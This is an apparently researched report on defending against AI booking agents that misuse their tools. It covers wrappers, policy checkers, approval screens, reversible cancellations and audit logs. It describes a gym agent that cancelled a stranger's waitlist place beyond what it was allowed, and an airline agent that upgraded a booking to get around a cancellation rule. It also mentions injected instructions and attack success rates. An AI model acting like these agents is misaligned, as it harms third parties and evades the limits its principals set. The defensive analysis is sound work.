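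At the gym, booking and cancelling would both be high-risk tools. During a plain booking task, the second model should reject a cancellation because nothing in the task so far calls for one. If the member had asked to move to the top of the waitlist, the model might approve the same cancellation as a sensible next step. It has no access to the provider's database, so it could not detect that reservation 51877 belonged to someone else unless an earlier response had included the name on it.

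## Tool restrictions and human approval on the agent's side

A gym member can't add an ownership check to the provider's server, and the provider may offer no credential narrower than the member's own login. But the member, or the company that runs the agent, controls the software between the model and the network. That software can hide the login from the model, give the model a few narrow tools and block all other requests.

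### A wrapper for a booking agent

Many agents have general tools that run shell commands or send any web request. An agent with such a tool can call `cancelReservation` even if nobody intended it to. The operator can replace these tools with a wrapper, a small program that offers the model only the actions a booking needs and sends the requests itself.

The wrapper should run under its own user account, separate from the agent's, so that only the wrapper can read the token. Pirch and colleagues examined four OpenClaw-style agents and found that all of them enforced limits on file access at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text. Operating systems separate enforcement from the programs it restricts, so that an attacker who takes over a program can't also rewrite its permissions. A firewall should let the agent reach only the wrapper and the model provider's servers.

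A wrapper for member 2207 might look like this:

```
TOKEN  = contents of a file that only the wrapper can read
MEMBER = 2207
mine   = table of bookings made here, saved on disk

find_classes(date):
    return the ID, name, start time and free places of each class

book(classId):
    class = provider.getClass(classId)
    if now() < class.start - 7 days: refuse, giving the opening time
    if mine has 3 upcoming or pending bookings: refuse
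    label = a new label, such as "B1"
    mine[label] = {class: class, status: "pending"}
    result = provider.createReservation(classId, MEMBER, TOKEN)
    if result is a refusal: delete mine[label] and report it
    if result has a reservation ID:
        mine[label].id = that ID
        mine[label].status = "booked"
        return label
    otherwise leave it pending and ask the member to check

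cancel(label):
    if label is not in mine, or is not "booked": refuse
    if the member does not approve: refuse
    provider.cancelReservation(mine[label].id, TOKEN)
```

The agent can't book for anyone else, because `book` has no argument for a member. It can't cancel a stranger's reservation either, because `cancel` accepts only labels that the wrapper has given out. If the agent learned the identifier 51877 and passed it to `cancel`, the wrapper would find no such label and refuse without contacting the provider. As with Hardy's capabilities, the agent can act only on what another program has given it.

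The "pending" status covers a request that times out after the provider has received it. Without that status, the agent might retry and leave the member with two bookings. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that also records each permitted call before sending it, so an agent can't repeat a one-off action while its outcome is unknown.

This wrapper can do less than the gym's app. It won't cancel a class that the member booked by hand, so the agent can't swap that class for another. If the gym extends its booking window, the wrapper will reject valid bookings until someone updates it. It also gives no protection if the agent can use a browser where the member is logged in to the gym's website.

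Operators can restrict an agent so much that it stops being useful. Sankar and colleagues gave agents read-only access in DTap, a collection of simulated applications for testing attacks. The success rate of malicious instructions given directly to the agents fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks they completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. A booking agent that can only read the timetable would be similarly safe, but it could not make bookings.

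### Progent's rules for tool calls

An agent that also handles email and payments would need many wrappers. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, propose a general checker that runs between an agent and all its tools. Each rule allows or forbids one tool, under conditions on the arguments. In simplified notation, the rules for booking Thursday's 6 pm class might be:

```
allow  classes            when date == "2026-09-17"
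allow  createReservation  when memberId == 2207
forbid cancelReservation  always
```

Progent applies "forbid" rules first and blocks any call that matches no rule. Ordinary code checks each call against the rules, but a language model writes the rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent gets new information. For example, once the timetable shows that the 6 pm class is number 8841, the model can propose limiting `createReservation` to that class.

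An attacker could try to influence these proposals, perhaps by planting instructions in a class description. Progent therefore compares each new policy with the old one. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, then a new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

which means that every call allowed by *P*′ was already allowed by *P*. A solver, a program that tests whether logical conditions can all hold at once, looks for a counterexample. Limiting bookings to class 8841 passes this test. Adding permission to cancel fails it, so the change needs approval.

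*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) reports that Progent cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the rule-writer, while the agent's success on ordinary tasks fell from 79.4% to 76.3%. Results were weaker when Yu and colleagues ran Progent's public code on AgentDojo's banking tasks with a smaller model, Gemma 4 26B. Attack success fell from 46.5% to 5.6%, and success on ordinary tasks fell from 79.2% to 62.5%. This comparison covered only 16 tasks and pitted Progent against the researchers' own system, which stopped all the attacks and completed 70.8% of the ordinary tasks. They traced 12 of the 16 successful attacks on Progent to two requests to pay a bill that didn't name the recipient's account, so the rules could not restrict payment to that account. A request to "book my usual class" would leave the class number unspecified in the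 same way.

Progent also assumes that the user's own request is harmless. As with PAuth, a request to move to the top of a waitlist might therefore produce rules that allow the necessary cancellations. The operator can prevent this with a permanent rule that no task can override. However, Progent's conditions cover only the arguments of a call, so a rule can forbid all cancellations or list the permitted reservation numbers, but it can't look up who owns reservation 51877. The wrapper avoids that lookup by keeping its own list.

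### Airline rules in a prompt and in code

A company's customer-service agent must follow many more rules than a gym member's agent. Researchers often study such agents with τ-bench, in which simulated customers ask an airline's agent to book, change or cancel flights, and with its successor, τ²-bench. The agent's prompt contains the airline's policy. For example, a customer may cancel any flight within 24 hours of booking, but after that an economy passenger usually needs travel insurance to cancel.

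The airline's tools don't enforce all of these rules. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) explains that the cancellation tool may check only that the reservation exists, much like the gym's `cancelReservation`. In the paper's tests of GPT-4o mini, 78% of failures left the database in the wrong state without any tool reporting an error.

*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes IBM's attempt to turn such a policy into code automatically. A language model first matches each passage of the policy to the tools it governs and writes examples of requests that comply with it or break it. A second step turns these examples into tests. A model then writes a guard for each tool and revises the code until it passes the tests or the model reaches a limit on attempts. Before every tool call, the guard checks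 the arguments, the conversation so far and the airline's records. If the call would break a rule, the guard blocks it and gives the agent the reason.

On 61 handwritten tests, the generated guards passed an average of 75% per tool. They still helped when the customer asked for something the policy forbids. Across 22 such tasks, the agent with guards succeeded in all ten attempts at 11, compared with five when the rules were only in the prompt and six when the policy was repeated before every action. These results come from the airline tasks in the original τ-bench, and Princeton's *Benchmark* page reports known faults in the grading or wording of 24 of those 50 tasks.

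Reddy and colleagues used a corrected set of tasks and wrote four guards by hand. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, had a model convert the airline's policy into a similar check. The table shows the average share of attempts that succeeded in the three studies:

| Agent or test | Rules only in the prompt | Rules also in code |
|---|---|---|
| IBM's 22 tasks | 45.0% | 68.5% |
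| GPT-4o mini, four guards | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-5.2, four guards | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, generated check | 39% | 54% |

The rows can't be compared because their tasks and set-ups differ. The GPT-4o mini result held up in a larger repeat, but nobody has repeated the GPT-5.2 test, and its margin of error runs from almost no gain to a gain of about 21 percentage points.

Code can also reliably enforce a wrong rule. In Reddy and colleagues' audit, the guard on cancellations blocked 161 calls, all correctly, but a guard on baggage blocked 42 calls, only two of them correctly. Yu and colleagues had a model extract rules from the airline's policy. One rule required the agent to authenticate the customer before using any tool, which blocked the tools that perform the authentication. Automatic checks for such faults left only ten of the 79 proposed rules, and those ten cut the share of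 the agent's changes that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6%.

A guard that checks each call separately can miss a sequence of calls that gets around a rule. In a case from *Soteria* (2026), a customer wanted to cancel two reservations. The agent, running on GPT-5.4-mini, first upgraded one of them to business class, because the airline lets business passengers cancel. The agent received a full score on the benchmark. A guard on cancellations would allow the call because the booking was now business class, so the operator would also need a rule about upgrades made in order to cancel.

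Guards on the agent's side add little when the server already enforces the rules. In τ²-bench's shop, where the tools check most conditions themselves, Reddy and colleagues' guards made no clear difference (62.5% success without guards, 57.8% with). A member gains most from a wrapper when the provider's own checks are poor, but usually cannot tell whether they are.

### Whether better models or prompts are enough

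Steinberger told Information Age that the latest leading models usually reject behaviour like the gym agent's, though he noted that he did not know which model was involved. If he is right, the problem may disappear without wrappers, and members could choose a better model or add a line to the prompt about respecting other people's bookings.

Zhang and colleagues tested how far written information can replace enforcement. Their agents worked through projects, some with dozens of requests, in which each step should happen only once unless the user asks for it again. Qwen3-235B, without reasoning before each turn, completed 38% of projects correctly from the conversation alone. An accurate checklist raised this to 55%, and a direct instruction at each turn, such as "already done", raised it to 84%. When code also refused forbidden steps, the figure was 98%.

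In one example, the agent acknowledged that the checklist marked a booking as done and then made it again. The same error could give a gym member two places. When the agent reasoned before each turn, the gaps narrowed and enforcement no longer had a significant advantage over direct instructions. A smaller model that rarely broke the airline's rules also gained nothing from having code check them. Better reasoning can therefore replace some enforcement, but an operator has to test the particular agent to find out how much.

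Stronger models can still break the rules in their prompts. In Reddy and colleagues' airline tests, the guards blocked at least one call in 43 of GPT-5.2's 250 attempts, or about 17%. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.2 and may do better, but if agents made all 6,000 weekly bookings at the invented gym and broke a rule in only 1% of them, that would still be 60 cases a week.

These cheating rates don't show how often an agent would cancel a stranger's gym class, since a model's rate of cheating can vary greatly with the task. But even the lowest rate, 0.8%, would mean 48 cases a week if agents made all 6,000 weekly bookings at the invented gym.

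Kay, of the security company Illumio, told Information Age that security can't depend "solely on whether an AI understands what is appropriate". The gym's agent described the reservations as other people's and still cancelled one. A better-behaved model is worth choosing because it makes fewer harmful requests, but it may still make one. The wrapper blocks any request to cancel reservation 51877, whichever model the agent uses.

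### When to ask for approval

An agent can stay within every limit and still do something the member didn't want, such as cancelling Tuesday's class instead of Thursday's. The wrapper can catch this by requiring the member's approval before it sends the request.

The agent doesn't need approval to read the timetable or to book the exact class the member named. The member should approve cancellations, payments and changes to account details, because these can cost money or be hard to reverse. A request to cancel another member's reservation should never reach the approval screen, since the member has no right to approve it.

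The airline policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025) requires the agent to list the details of any change to a booking and get an explicit "yes" before making it. In Yu and colleagues' tests, 66.3% of the changes an unguarded agent made broke this policy if each change needed its own confirmation, and 36.8% did if one confirmation could cover several.

A useful approval screen describes the consequences in words the member can check:

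```
Cancel your place in Thursday's 6 pm spin class (17 September)?
The class is full and 4 people are waiting, so you may not get your place back.
There is no fee if you cancel before 6 pm on Wednesday.
```

[Cancel my place]    [Keep it]
```

A member would learn almost nothing from an approval prompt like "Allow `cancelReservation(51906)`?" The wrapper should write the prompt from the provider's records, not from the model's description of the request. If the model has confused two classes, it may describe the class the member meant to cancel while the request cancels the other one.

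Each approval should also apply to one exact request. In Sankar and colleagues' design, a confirmation covers a particular call with the records as they stood at the time, and the agent can use it only once. If the customer agrees to cancel booking B1, the agent can't use that agreement to cancel B2. The confirmation also has to come through a screen the agent doesn't control, so a statement in a web page or email that the customer has agreed has no effect. Across their τ²-bench runs, the checker blocked 338 changes that the customer hadn't confirmed and 268 calls involving records the customer didn't own, though some calls may be in both groups. The models tested were fairly small, so the numbers may be lower for leading models.

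People often agree to approval requests without reading them. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) found in *Android Permissions* that only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions screen when they installed a phone app, in both an online survey and a laboratory study. The study is old and did not involve AI agents, but a member who has approved the same kind of request many times has even less reason to read the next one carefully.

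In Progent's main test, Shi and colleagues imitated a careless user by automatically accepting every expansion of the agent's permissions, and attacks still succeeded only 1.0% of the time. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Nearly all the protection therefore came from the automatic limits. People reviewing rules in an experiment are probably more attentive than a member on the way to work, so review could help less in everyday use.

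People should find it easier to read each approval request if there are fewer of them. Only 6% of Progent's policy updates needed approval. If a gym member books three classes a week and cancels one, approving every change takes four decisions, while approving only cancellations takes one. If booking opens at midnight, the agent can ask the member the afternoon before to approve the exact class. If the member doesn't answer a request to cancel, the wrapper should keep the booking.

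ASD linked the gym incident to risks described in its guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. In its notice, ASD recommended low-risk tasks and human review, and told individuals not to give agents broad access or decision-making authority. The advice about low-risk tasks is hard to apply here because booking a gym class looks low-risk, and the harm came from a single operation within that task. The advice on human review fits better, since a waitlist involves both a third-party service and other users. A screen showing that the agent was about to remove another member would have given Bird a chance to stop it, while the wrapper would have blocked the request without asking him.

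## Making cancellations reversible and traceable

When Bird told the agent to put the stranger back on the waitlist, the gym's server correctly refused. `joinWaitlist` creates a new entry, and an ordinary member has no authority to create one for somebody else. A new entry would also have gone to the back of the queue, behind Bird. The agent apparently found no operation that could return a cancelled entry to its old position.

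Relaxing the check on `joinWaitlist` so that agents can repair their mistakes would create a second flaw. By default, TeamUp, a booking system for classes, moves the next eligible person on the waitlist straight into any place that opens more than a day before the class (Perez, *Waitlist overview*). Under such rules, a caller who could add strangers to waitlists could end up enrolling them in classes they never wanted. The gym instead needed an operation that could only return an entry to its previous state.

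### Cancelling without deleting

Soft deletion means marking a record as deleted while keeping it in the database. Google's API design rule *Soft delete* gives recovery from mistakes as the main reason for doing this. The server stores the deletion time and a later time when it will permanently remove the record. Until then, a separate operation can restore it.

At the gym, cancelling a waitlist place could work like this:

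1. The server checks that the caller may cancel the entry, using the ownership rule described earlier.
2. It changes the entry's status from "waiting" to "cancelled" but keeps its sequence number, which records when the member joined.
3. It sets a deadline for restoring the entry, such as 24 hours later or the start of the class, whichever comes first.
4. It notifies the member who held the place.
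5. If that member or a receptionist asks for the place back in time, the server changes the status to "waiting" again.

The code for the last step might be:

```
waitlist.restore(caller, entryId):
    entry = find and lock(entryId)
    if decide(caller, "restoreEntry", entry) != ALLOW:
        refuse with 403
    if entry.status != "cancelled": refuse with 409
    if now() > entry.restoreUntil: refuse
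    entry.status = "waiting"
```

A 409 response means the request conflicts with the record's current state. The function has no argument for a member or a position, so nobody can use it to add a person or jump the queue. Anyone entitled to cancel an entry can also restore it. If a flaw lets a stranger's agent cancel the entry, that agent can't restore it, so the holder or the front desk has to do it.

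Google requires a separate permission for removing records permanently. Without it, an agent allowed to cancel bookings could also make them impossible to restore. Google also advises leaving deleted records out of lists unless the caller asks for them. If one of the gym's queries counted cancelled entries and another didn't, a member could appear third on one screen and fourth on another.

Some booking systems already let callers restore cancelled bookings. SynXis' *Reinstate Reservations* describes an operation that returns a cancelled hotel booking to "Confirmed" with its original details and confirmation number. The caller can't change anything else in the same request. The operation doesn't work for bookings made with loyalty points, which suggests that reversing a payment can be harder than reversing a status. By contrast, Wix's *cancelTicketReservation( )* immediately releases event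 tickets for sale, and Wix warns that the reservation can't be restored.

Developers should state any limits on reversing a cancellation in the API's documentation, where an agent can read them. The Next Web reports that Graham Barlow of TechRadar now tells agents in every prompt to take no irreversible action without asking first. An agent can follow that instruction only if it can find out which actions are irreversible.

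### A waitlist of four

Suppose Thursday's 6 pm spin class has 20 bikes, all booked, and four people are waiting. On Monday at 8.30 pm, member 2207's agent cancels member 3310's entry through a server that lacks the ownership check. The table shows everyone's position before the cancellation and in two possible outcomes after it.

| | Member 3310 | Member 1046 | Member 2981 | Member 2207 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
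| Sequence number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Before the cancellation | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
| After the cancellation | Off the list | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Restored before a bike becomes free | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
| Restored after member 1046 gets a bike | 1st | In the class | 2nd | 3rd |

If member 3310 restores the entry at 9 pm and nobody has left the class, the server only has to change one status, because the old sequence number puts everyone back in order. If member 3310 had used `joinWaitlist` instead, the server would have issued number 5 and placed them last.

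Suppose someone gives up a bike at 8.45 pm. Under TeamUp's default rules, the server immediately books member 1046 into the class because it is almost three days away. The class is full again when member 3310 responds, although that bike should have been theirs. Taking it from member 1046 would harm another member who did nothing wrong. The server should return member 3310 to the top of the waitlist for the next free bike, and a receptionist could add them to the class if the gym has a spare bike.

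Hotels face the same problem. According to Oracle's *Reinstating Reservations*, restoring a booking in its OPERA Cloud hotel software takes a room out of availability again, and staff need extra permissions to overbook. If the original room type is no longer available, Oracle's *Reinstating Cancelled Reservations* tells staff to choose another. A gym could similarly offer member 3310 a place in a different class.

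In the day before a class, TeamUp by default reserves an open place for one person for 30 minutes, then offers it to the next. If member 1046 has an offer when member 3310 restores their entry, the server should let the 30 minutes run. If member 1046 doesn't accept, the next offer goes to member 3310.

### Telling the person affected

Member 3310 can ask for the place back only after learning that it was cancelled. Oracle's *Managing Reservation Cancellation* explains that staff who cancel a booking in its hotel software get a cancellation number and can choose to email the guest a confirmation. An optional email works when the guest asked for the cancellation. A gym should notify the member automatically, because the person who caused the cancellation may have no reason to tell them.

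*New order cancellation webhook events* describes automatic messages that Duffel, whose API sells flights, sends to the software of businesses that use the API. Duffel sends one message when a program starts a cancellation and another when a program confirms it. The business still has to tell its passenger about the cancellation.

The gym's notice should go to the contact details in member 3310's account, never to an address supplied in the cancel request. It should name the class, give the time of the cancellation and the deadline for reversing it, and include a link that restores only this entry. It shouldn't name member 2207, whom the front desk can identify from the records if there is a complaint.

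### Holds and confirmation

Many booking APIs split a booking into a temporary hold and a later confirmation. Wix's *Create Held Reservation* holds a restaurant table for 10 minutes while the customer enters their details, and a separate call makes the reservation. Expedia Group's *Hold and Resume* does the same for hotel rooms, without charging the traveller during the hold. If the traveller abandons the booking, the room goes back on sale automatically.

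Holds would make it safer for an agent to swap a Tuesday class for a Thursday one. The agent could hold a place in the Thursday class, cancel the Tuesday booking, and then confirm Thursday's. If it couldn't get the hold, it would keep the Tuesday booking. A gym that limits members to three bookings would have to allow a fourth as a hold during a swap.

Agents could also use holds to block places that nobody intends to take. The ticketing system gomus releases a hold after five minutes by default. A program can renew the hold repeatedly, but only for up to an hour in total. The provider should limit how many holds each member can have, since an agent could otherwise start a new one whenever the old one ended.

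A cancellation can have two steps. Duffel's *Cancelling an Order* describes a process in which the program first requests a quote showing the refund, where the money will go and when the quote expires. The order stays unchanged until the program confirms the quote in a second call, and Duffel rejects any quote except the latest. An agent's approval screen could show these details to the user before the second call.

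An extra confirmation step would not have replaced the ownership check, because the gym's agent could have confirmed its own cancellation. But it would have let the agent test the operation without removing anyone. If the server had returned a quote for a stranger's place, that would have been good evidence of the flaw. The quote step needs an ownership check too, or it could reveal other members' bookings.

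### Retrying without acting twice

An idempotency key lets an agent retry a timed-out request without risking a second booking. The key is a long random string that the agent's software attaches to the request and reuses for every retry. If the server has already completed a request with that key, it returns the earlier result instead of processing the request again.

The draft standard *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026) proposes a common form for these keys. If a retry arrives while the server is still processing the original request, the server should return a 409 error. If a caller reuses a key with different contents, the server should return a 422, which rejects the request as invalid. The server should store each key with something that identifies the caller, so that nobody can get another customer's result by guessing a key.

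The agent's runtime or wrapper should generate the request key, because a language model might write a new one for each attempt, and the server would then treat every retry as a new request. With request keys, the wrapper in the previous section could safely retry a booking that timed out instead of asking the member to check.

Cancelling the same reservation twice usually does no extra harm unless someone restores it in between. Suppose an agent cancels its user's class, the reply gets lost, and the user restores the class by hand. A late retry would then cancel it again. Square accepts both a request key and a version number with each cancellation. In its example, a program cancels version 1 of a booking and the response contains version 2. If restoring the booking made it version 3, the server could reject a late retry that still specified version 1, even after the key had expired.

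### Limiting the number of cancellations

Most limits on API requests protect the server from overload. The *cancelReservation* operation in Amazon's API for sellers allows five requests a second by default, with bursts of up to 20. At five a second, a caller could cancel all of the example gym's 6,000 weekly reservations in 20 minutes.

A limit that protects customers has to be much lower. The gym's members can have only three upcoming bookings and perhaps a few waitlist places, so five cancellations a day would be enough for nearly all of them. As with bookings, the server should count cancellations by member as well as by token. Receptionists need a higher limit and a separate operation for cancelling a whole class when an instructor is ill.

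The provider can also count how many different people a credential affects. For an ordinary member that number should be one, or slightly more for a parent who manages children's bookings. The server could suspend a member's right to cancel and alert the provider as soon as that member's credential removes one unrelated person. This would not have saved the stranger's place at the gym, but it would have protected the two people still ahead of Bird.

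These fixed limits don't depend on the user's task. If a member asks an agent to cancel one class and it cancels three, a daily limit of five cancellations will not stop it. Surapani and colleagues compared ten families of security mechanisms and found none that calculates or enforces a limit on an agent's total actions relative to its task.

### What to record

An audit record is a stored account of one request and the server's decision about it. For the cancellation of member 3310's place, it might contain:

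| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 September 2026, 8.30 pm and 7 seconds | Putting events in order |
| User | Member 2207 | Finding whose authority the caller used |
| Agent | FitHelper | Separating the agent's requests from the member's own |
| Token | A fingerprint of the token | Revoking it and finding its other requests |
| Operation and record | `cancelReservation`, 51877 | Identifying the change |
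| Affected member | Member 3310 | Knowing whom to notify |
| Decision and rule | Allowed: "caller has an active membership" | Finding the faulty check |
| Earlier state | Waiting, sequence number 1 | Restoring the place |

The server can fill in the agent's name only if the token identifies both the user and the agent. The provider's developers can tell from the rule whether the code made the wrong check or none. Once they know about the flaw, they can search for every cancellation where the user was neither the affected member nor front-desk staff. That search would find other people who had lost places without knowing why.

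The server should save the record in the same transaction as the change, so that neither can exist without the other. It has to save refusals separately, because rolling back a refused operation would erase its record too. Ordinary staff accounts should be able to add records but not edit them.

The provider's records don't include what the user asked for. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent for the cheapest flight to Tokyo, and a second agent pays $847. The user should be able to trace that charge back through both agents to the original request. The agent's operator therefore has to keep its own log, and it can use the request key to link its entries to the provider's.

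### Settling the facts of the gym case

A record like this would show whether the gym's agent cancelled the stranger's place before or after Bird asked to move up. The excerpt of the ABC's report in Schneier on Security's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026) puts Bird's question before the agent's message about the cancellation, but doesn't give the time of the cancellation itself. The provider could compare the recorded cancellation time with the time of Bird's question on WhatsApp, if both clocks were accurate.

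The provider could also check the agent's claims about the API against the records. These should contain a successful `cancelReservation` call, followed by refused calls to `createReservation` and `joinWaitlist` for the same person. If the cancellation is missing, the agent misreported what it did. If a rule for staff allowed the cancellation, the gym gave Bird's account the wrong permissions, and a missing ownership check is not the explanation.

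Even complete records would not be enough to determine who was to blame, because they couldn't show why the agent chose to test the operation on a real person.

### Delay, storage and privacy

Keeping a cancelled waitlist entry doesn't disadvantage anyone else, because the other members still move up. But if the server reserves a cancelled place in the class in case the holder wants it back, the people waiting can't have it. Two hours before a class, a free place can be offered to four people in turn if each has 30 minutes to accept, but to only three if the server first holds it for half an hour. The gym could release such places immediately and accept that some holders won't get theirs back. Long holds also block other customers. In an example from SynXis' *On-Hold Reservation*, a hotel room stays off sale for up to six hours while a guest decides.

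Storing these records costs little if the provider is selective. The hypothetical provider with 500 gyms and three million weekly bookings would store about 9 gigabytes a week, at three records per booking and one kilobyte per record. Timetable requests could add far more. One agent that checked for a free place every ten seconds for three weeks would make 181,440 requests. The provider could keep full records of changes and refusals, but only a count of successful timetable requests.

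The records also contain personal information, such as where a member plans to be on Thursday at 6 pm. A booking for a pregnancy yoga class reveals something about the member's health. The provider should store member numbers instead of names, let only a few staff read the records, and never store a working token. According to Surapani and colleagues, tracing actions to people while preserving their privacy is an unsolved problem.

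Deleting records early protects members' privacy but can destroy evidence. The gym's agent acted in April 2026 or earlier, and the ABC published its report in August. A provider that deleted its records after 30 days would have had none left to check by August, unless it had saved the relevant ones when Bird's email arrived.
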